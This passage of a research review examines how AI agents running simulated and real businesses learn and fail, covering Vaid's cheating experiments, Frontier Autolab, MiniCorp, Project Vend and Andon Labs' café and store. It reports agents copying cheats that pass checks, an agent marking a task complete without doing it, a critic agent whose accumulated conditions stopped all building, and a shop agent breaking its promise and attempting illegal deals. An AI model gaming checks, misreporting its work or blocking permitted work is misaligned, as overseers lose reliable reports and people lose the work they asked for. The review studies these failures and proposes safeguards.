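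Vaid offers two compatible explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that it supplies a method. Vaid measured internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found some support for the permission explanation. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told outright that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 after it was shown an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it was shown the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

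Written notes have a weak effect, but they could still keep an organization from forgetting. A company's shared file would normally remain as agents come and go. A new agent would read it, see what had passed and probably do the same. The company would then have a lasting routine of cheating even though no individual agent had kept the habit. Shao's refund agent came closer to learning in the ordinary sense, because it acted, received a rating, stored the experience and changed what it did later.

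An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving some agents the code for a cheat but not its result, and others a description of the result but not the code. All the agents would then work on a different kind of task, where the original code was useless. If agents only imitate methods, few should cheat on the new task, but if they learn what the organization accepts, those who saw only the result should cheat too. The researchers could then replace the agents and keep the shared file, or keep the agents and delete the file, to find out whether the lesson is stored in the agents or the file. They could also repair the check, since a habit learned from results should fade once cheating is no longer rewarded.

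If the cheat spreads mainly because agents learn how to do it, the company should delete rejected cheats from the shared file, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that works. If it spreads mainly because agents learn that it's allowed, the company should change what it accepts. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, getting warnings to the team before the system accepts anything, and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

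## What agent-run companies show, simulated and real

Vaid's agents worked for a few rounds on a single programming problem, but a competency trap or a slowly falling target may take years to do serious harm. To study longer periods, researchers have let agents run whole companies, some simulated and some real. These trials cover more of the learning loop than most experiments, because agents do much of the acting, remembering and deciding. But there are very few such trials, and some have serious flaws.

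### A simulated firm from 1990 to 2040

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, took a simulated technology firm through nine eras, the first beginning in 1990 and the last in 2040. Language models play sixteen roles, among them executives, researchers and a "Red Team" that attacks every proposal. The firm's only goal is to become the most important company each era could produce, even if that means giving up its present business. Each era has five steps:

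1. A judge, which is also a language model, writes a briefing from facts that were public before the era began.
2. Three departments each write a memo with two proposals.
3. The Red Team attacks the proposals, and the chief executive decides what the firm will build and what it will drop.
4. The judge describes what happened next and scores the decision from 0 to 10 on five points.
5. The judge adds lessons to the Playbook, the firm's long-term memory. From the second era on, every memo has to cite a lesson or argue against one.

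The judge compares the six eras that begin between 1990 and 2020 with history, and the 2026 era with the current market. The last two eras are forecasts, so the judge can check them only for plausibility and consistency. Ghosh ran the simulation four times, once with Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with an OpenAI model.

In all 24 historical eras, the judge rated the firm higher for recognizing the coming change than for choosing where to build. The average gap was 1.9 points. The run with Claude gives some idea of what happened:

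| Era begins | Idea in a memo | What the firm chose to build | Where the profits went, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Hypertext and an index across networks | A gateway for mail and addresses | Operating systems, routers and internet access, then browsers and indexes |
| 1996 | Ranking search results by clicks | An exchange for business documents | Search and paid listings |
| 2008 | A revival of neural networks | An exchange for actions inside apps | Auctions for app installations, run by the platforms |
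| 2014 | Deep learning on graphics chips | A general moderation service | Chips, computing power and labeled data |

The firm kept click-based ranking as a research project in 1996 and dropped it two years later. Ghosh concludes that the boards chose whatever the firm could do with its existing assets. March's account of exploitation would predict this.

Some of the gap may come from how the simulation was set up. The departments make six proposals and the board picks one direction. If each proposal independently had a one-in-four chance of naming the decisive change, at least one would name it 82 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁶), while a board choosing at random would pick it 25 percent of the time. The rules also required a first product that fewer than twenty people could build with the money available at the time, which nearly ruled out making chips in 2014. The judge also penalized any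 use of later knowledge, so a board that chose web search in 1996 might have lost points for it. Human boards under the same rules might have shown a similar gap.

### The critic that stopped the firm from building anything

In one of the four runs, the Red Team worked in a separate session that continued from era to era. It attached numerical conditions to the firm's plans, such as stopping if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirmed they had the problem. Every board adopted the conditions and decided to run a small trial by hand before writing any software. Over fifty simulated years, the firm moved from support records for office networks to problems with online orders, then to payment disputes, and finally to checking other companies' workflows, without ever building a product.

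Each condition may have been reasonable, but together they can reject most good ideas. A good idea with an 80 percent chance of passing each of five tests has only a 33 percent chance of passing all of them.

This firm averaged 66.0 out of 100 in the historical eras, the highest of any firm, while the others averaged 60.0 to 65.0. One of the five scores rewarded avoiding hindsight, so a firm that said little about the future did well on it. Ghosh concludes that the scoring penalized bold claims more than missed opportunities. A company that judged its managers this way would reward them for doing nothing.

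The same firm stored 15 lessons in its Playbook, all about how to test an idea, and changed its identity at only three of eight transitions between eras. The other three firms stored lessons about markets, customers or technology and changed at all eight. Ghosh infers that what a firm remembers determines what kind of firm it becomes. That fits the evidence on skill files, but the firm with the narrow Playbook also had the strong critic, so either could have caused the difference. The critic's demands may also have filled the Playbook with testing procedures. Frequent change isn't clearly a success either, since the rules required every firm to reinvent itself unless it could argue for staying the same.

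Unlike most real firms, the firm in the Claude run could learn how its rejected options turned out. Its Playbook included a warning to be suspicious of comfortable options. After several options it had rejected as too comfortable grew into large businesses, the judge softened the warning.

### Learning or remembering?

Scores rose over the historical eras in every run, by 1.4 to 2.6 points per era. The firm may have learned, or the models, which already knew the history of technology, may have remembered more about recent decades. Ghosh's data can't distinguish these explanations. The judge gave a separate score for avoiding hindsight leakage, which occurs when a decision relies on knowledge of what happened afterward. That score tended to fall as the total rose, with a correlation of −0.58 within runs.

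A briefing can reveal later events through its choice of facts, even if every fact in it is old. One 1990 briefing drew attention to a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system, written by somebody at the physics laboratory CERN. The proposal was public, but few people in 1990 would have singled it out.

Ghosh's audit found other problems. The same model played the firm and the judge in every run. No run used sixteen independent agents, and in two runs a single session played every role. The three later runs probably had access to the first run's records, and one reused the first run's company names and ideas for four eras. The human operator also leaked knowledge of later events. During an outage in the Claude run, the operator wrote the 2020 board decision, which told the firm to watch for a model very much like GPT-3, released five months later.

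So the 24 out of 24 result reflects a regularity in how these models play and score this game, but it is much weaker evidence about agent-run firms in general. Ghosh proposes repeating the test with an invented history that is not in any model's training data.

### A shop that advertised only when told to

An invented market avoids most of this problem. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online marketplace in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol manage a new seller. Shoppers use 1,000 search queries. Each search returns a page of ads and ordinary results, and the simulator determines whether the shopper clicks and buys. Rival sellers adjust their prices and ads in response to their own results. The agents have permanent jobs, such as managing supply or demand, and choose from a fixed list of actions. An agent acting as chief executive approves or rejects their proposals,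 and approved proposals take effect the following week.

Past clicks and sales partly determine the order of the ordinary results. A new product with few sales therefore ranks low, which keeps its sales low. Advertising can break this cycle, but the early ads may lose money.

Zeng and colleagues ran the company for 26 weeks from the same starting point with and without guidance. In the guided run, they told the chief executive and the heads of advertising and finance to accept short-term losses on ads to learn about the market and build future sales.

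| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on ads | About $1,700 | About $50 |
| Revenue | About $31,000 | Under $200 |
| Gross profit before ads | $3,645 | $43 |
| Gross profit after ads | $1,913 | −$7 |

The profit figures exclude refunds, written-off stock and overheads. Still, the unguided firm gave up on advertising after spending very little, which fits learning myopia. The guided firm kept exploring because people had told it to.

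But the guidance nearly gave away the answer, because the researchers had built a market in which ads raise later sales and then told the agents to be patient with ads. In a market where ads never paid off, the same instruction could have wasted $1,700 of the firm's money. A fair test of judgment would include both kinds of market and leave the agents to find out which one they were in. The comparison also relies on a single pair of runs.

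The agents did explore on their own when a trial was cheap. In week 11 of the guided run, one agent noticed that certain searches often led to purchases, including one for a fast charger compatible with the Pixel 9 phone. Without anyone suggesting it, the agent added that wording to the title of the firm's charger, and weekly sales rose from 91 to 189. The increase can't have lasted. At $24.95 each, 189 chargers a week bring in about $4,700, so the firm would have passed its revenue for the entire run in less than seven weeks.

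Changing a title also produces a result within days, while advertising loses money for weeks before it turns a profit, so the agents' choices again fit learning myopia.

### Requests that went nowhere

In one case recorded in MiniCorp, the supply manager agent found 19 out-of-stock products still on sale and asked the demand manager agent to pause them. The demand manager sent detailed replies full of data, but marked the task complete without pausing anything. Zeng and colleagues call this evasive, though an agent that had misunderstood the request might have left much the same record. Either way, a company that counted completed tasks would have missed the problem.

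Messages helped in other cases. When six in-stock products were switched off, the supply manager noticed but had no authority to switch them back on. The demand manager had the authority and could see the same data, but was busy with something else until the message arrived.

To measure this more systematically, Zeng and colleagues put the firm through ten difficult situations, twice each, for eight weeks per run. In 11 of the 20 runs, an agent proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it. In four more, the firm did part of what the situation required. The researchers did not score profit, because eight weeks is too short for a good repair to pay for itself.

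Agents in a simulated market may learn habits that work only because of how the simulator is built, even if they aren't trying to exploit it. Zeng and colleagues call this risk simulator overfitting, and they checked whether MiniCorp's market responds to changes as real markets do. After a four-week price cut of 20 percent, for example, sales stayed 31 percent above normal for the next four weeks because the extra purchases had improved the product's ranking. Studies of real marketplaces have found effects in the same direction. But if many real customers stocked up during a sale and bought less afterward, an agent trained in MiniCorp would learn to cut prices too often. The researchers haven't yet repeated these checks in differently configured markets, and they didn't test whether the agents' habits would work in a real shop.

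### Project Vend

Customers in a real shop can act in ways a simulator's rules don't allow. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the fridge.

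The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, gave items away and turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

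The second phase went better, and weeks with a loss became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, especially a requirement that the agent research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory.

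Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and missed many of the same problems. Neither saw a problem with a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance until an employee told them it was illegal. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Another employee stopped the shopkeeper from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

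It is hard to tell which changes made the shop profitable, because the two companies upgraded the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and the customers grew tired of haggling. In another trial of the system, at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts.

### A store and a café

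In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm managed by one called Mona. Each business has a lead agent and other agents for jobs such as purchasing, according to Fortune (2026). Human employees do the physical work.

The café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Two one-off deals probably made up almost a third of that. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 a purchase, fewer than ten purchases would bring in less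 than $100 a day, compared with an average of nearly $290 in the first two weeks.

Mona's best-known mistakes were in ordering supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an order for 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and another for 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Mona also ordered too much bread on some days and none on others. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee suggested to the Associated Press that Mona forgot what it had bought because old orders dropped out of the text the model could process at one time. That would be a failure to remember experience, which an agent must do before it can learn the wrong thing from it.

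Andon Labs later replaced Mona's Gemini model with GPT-5.5 to compare the two. The new version checked the stock down to the last box, but *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) describes a reporter's visit when most of the menu was unavailable. The café, which had previously ordered too much, now seemed to order too little.

At the San Francisco store, Luna forgot a rule it had written. Its staff handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals and did not apply the rule until a person at Andon Labs asked it to search its own guidelines. It then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Goryachev reports that Lukas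 Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Levitt and March expected computers to make stored rules easier to retrieve. Luna's handbook was easy to retrieve, but the agent didn't think to consult it. *On Running a Real Business*, Luna's account of its work, helps explain why nobody noticed earlier. Luna describes asking Andon Labs for help with problems such as a broken checkout tool and making most other decisions alone, an arrangement that works only for problems the agent recognizes.

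People had to step in repeatedly in both projects:

| Mistake | What happened next | Who prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwise discounts (office shop) | They returned within days of a promise to stop, then fell in the second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs, with new instructions and an AI chief executive |
| Prices below cost (office shop) | Losses became rare | Anthropic and Andon Labs, with new tools and required checks |
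| Illegal or unauthorized deals (office shop) | The agents backed down each time | Individual employees |
| Too many supplies (café) | Closer checks, but most of the menu ran out | Andon Labs, by changing the model |
| Ignored lateness rule (store) | The agent recommended dismissal | A member of Andon Labs' staff |

### What each kind of evidence can support

The café's losses do not prove that Mona managed it badly, because a new café can fail under a human manager too. Company cases rarely include a comparable business run another way, which also makes Zillow and Klarna hard to interpret. News coverage also distorts the record, because it reports mistakes such as an order for 120 useless eggs and leaves out routine correct orders. These businesses were also experiments. Andon Labs formally employed the store's workers and guaranteed their pay, so a loss did not threaten them as it would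 in an ordinary small business.

Abstract models such as March's simulation and NK landscapes do allow that comparison, because researchers can rerun the same simulated firm with one thing changed. But these models can't show how often their assumptions hold in real firms.

Simulated firms that run on language models replace some of those assumptions with actual model behavior. They are the best place to find unexpected failures, such as the critic that prevented every product, but a change of model or instructions could remove the failure. Their customers and colleagues are also simulated, and *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still don't know whether language models are valid substitutes for people in such tests. It also reports that only 118 of 522 prominent AI benchmarks are described as including any of the conditions that make work in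 organizations difficult, such as divided authority or scattered information. A high score on most benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can run a company.

Preregistered experiments such as Vaid's are much better at isolating a cause, because the researchers change one feature at a time and state their plans in advance. But these experiments usually test one link in the learning loop, and something else in a company may strengthen or cancel the effect.

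Combining these kinds of evidence helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a prediction is as likely to be true as false, and a trial would support it 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. One supporting trial raises the probability that the prediction is true to 67 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 80 percent. If the second trial repeats the first one's flaws, the probability stays at 67 percent. So three later runs of Frontier Autolab that probably had access to the first add less evidence than three fresh runs would, and a test in a real shop supports a simulation's result more than another simulation would.

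By this standard, some predictions have broader support than others:

| Prediction | Abstract models | Experiments and simulated firms | Real organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on similar models miss the same mistakes | Wang shows the consequences but assumes the shared errors | Different models often choose the same wrong answer | Project Vend's AI chief executive |
| Stored lessons steer later decisions, for better or worse | March's organizational code | Skill files, misleading lessons and false notes | Project Vend's required checks |
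| Agents bring in methods that people would have missed | Machine learners in March's model | The network puzzle | The trading desk |
| Agents give up too early on options that pay off late | Self-confirming equilibria | One pair of MiniCorp runs | No clear case |
| Agents repeat whatever passes a check | Changing goals one at a time can sacrifice earlier gains, a related problem | Vaid's experiments and the refund agent | No clear case |

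The prediction about similar reviewers is the most convincing for AI agents. Researchers measured the shared errors on thousands of questions, and Anthropic later encountered the problem in a working shop without looking for it. The prediction that stored lessons steer decisions is also well supported, but whether the lessons help or hurt depends on what they contain.

All three kinds of evidence for new methods, including a real trading desk, support optimists, but the machines in those cases learned from their own trials or from data about results. A language model trained mostly on human writing may have less to add, so this evidence doesn't automatically apply to today's agents. MiniCorp's new product title is a single encouraging example.

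The pessimists' claim about options that pay off late rests on sound theory but has almost no direct evidence from agents. It would be easy to test, since MiniCorp can replay the same market many times. Loss of human skill would be much harder to study in these trials. The store and the café opened less than a year ago with newly hired staff, so they had no experienced managers whose judgment could decline.
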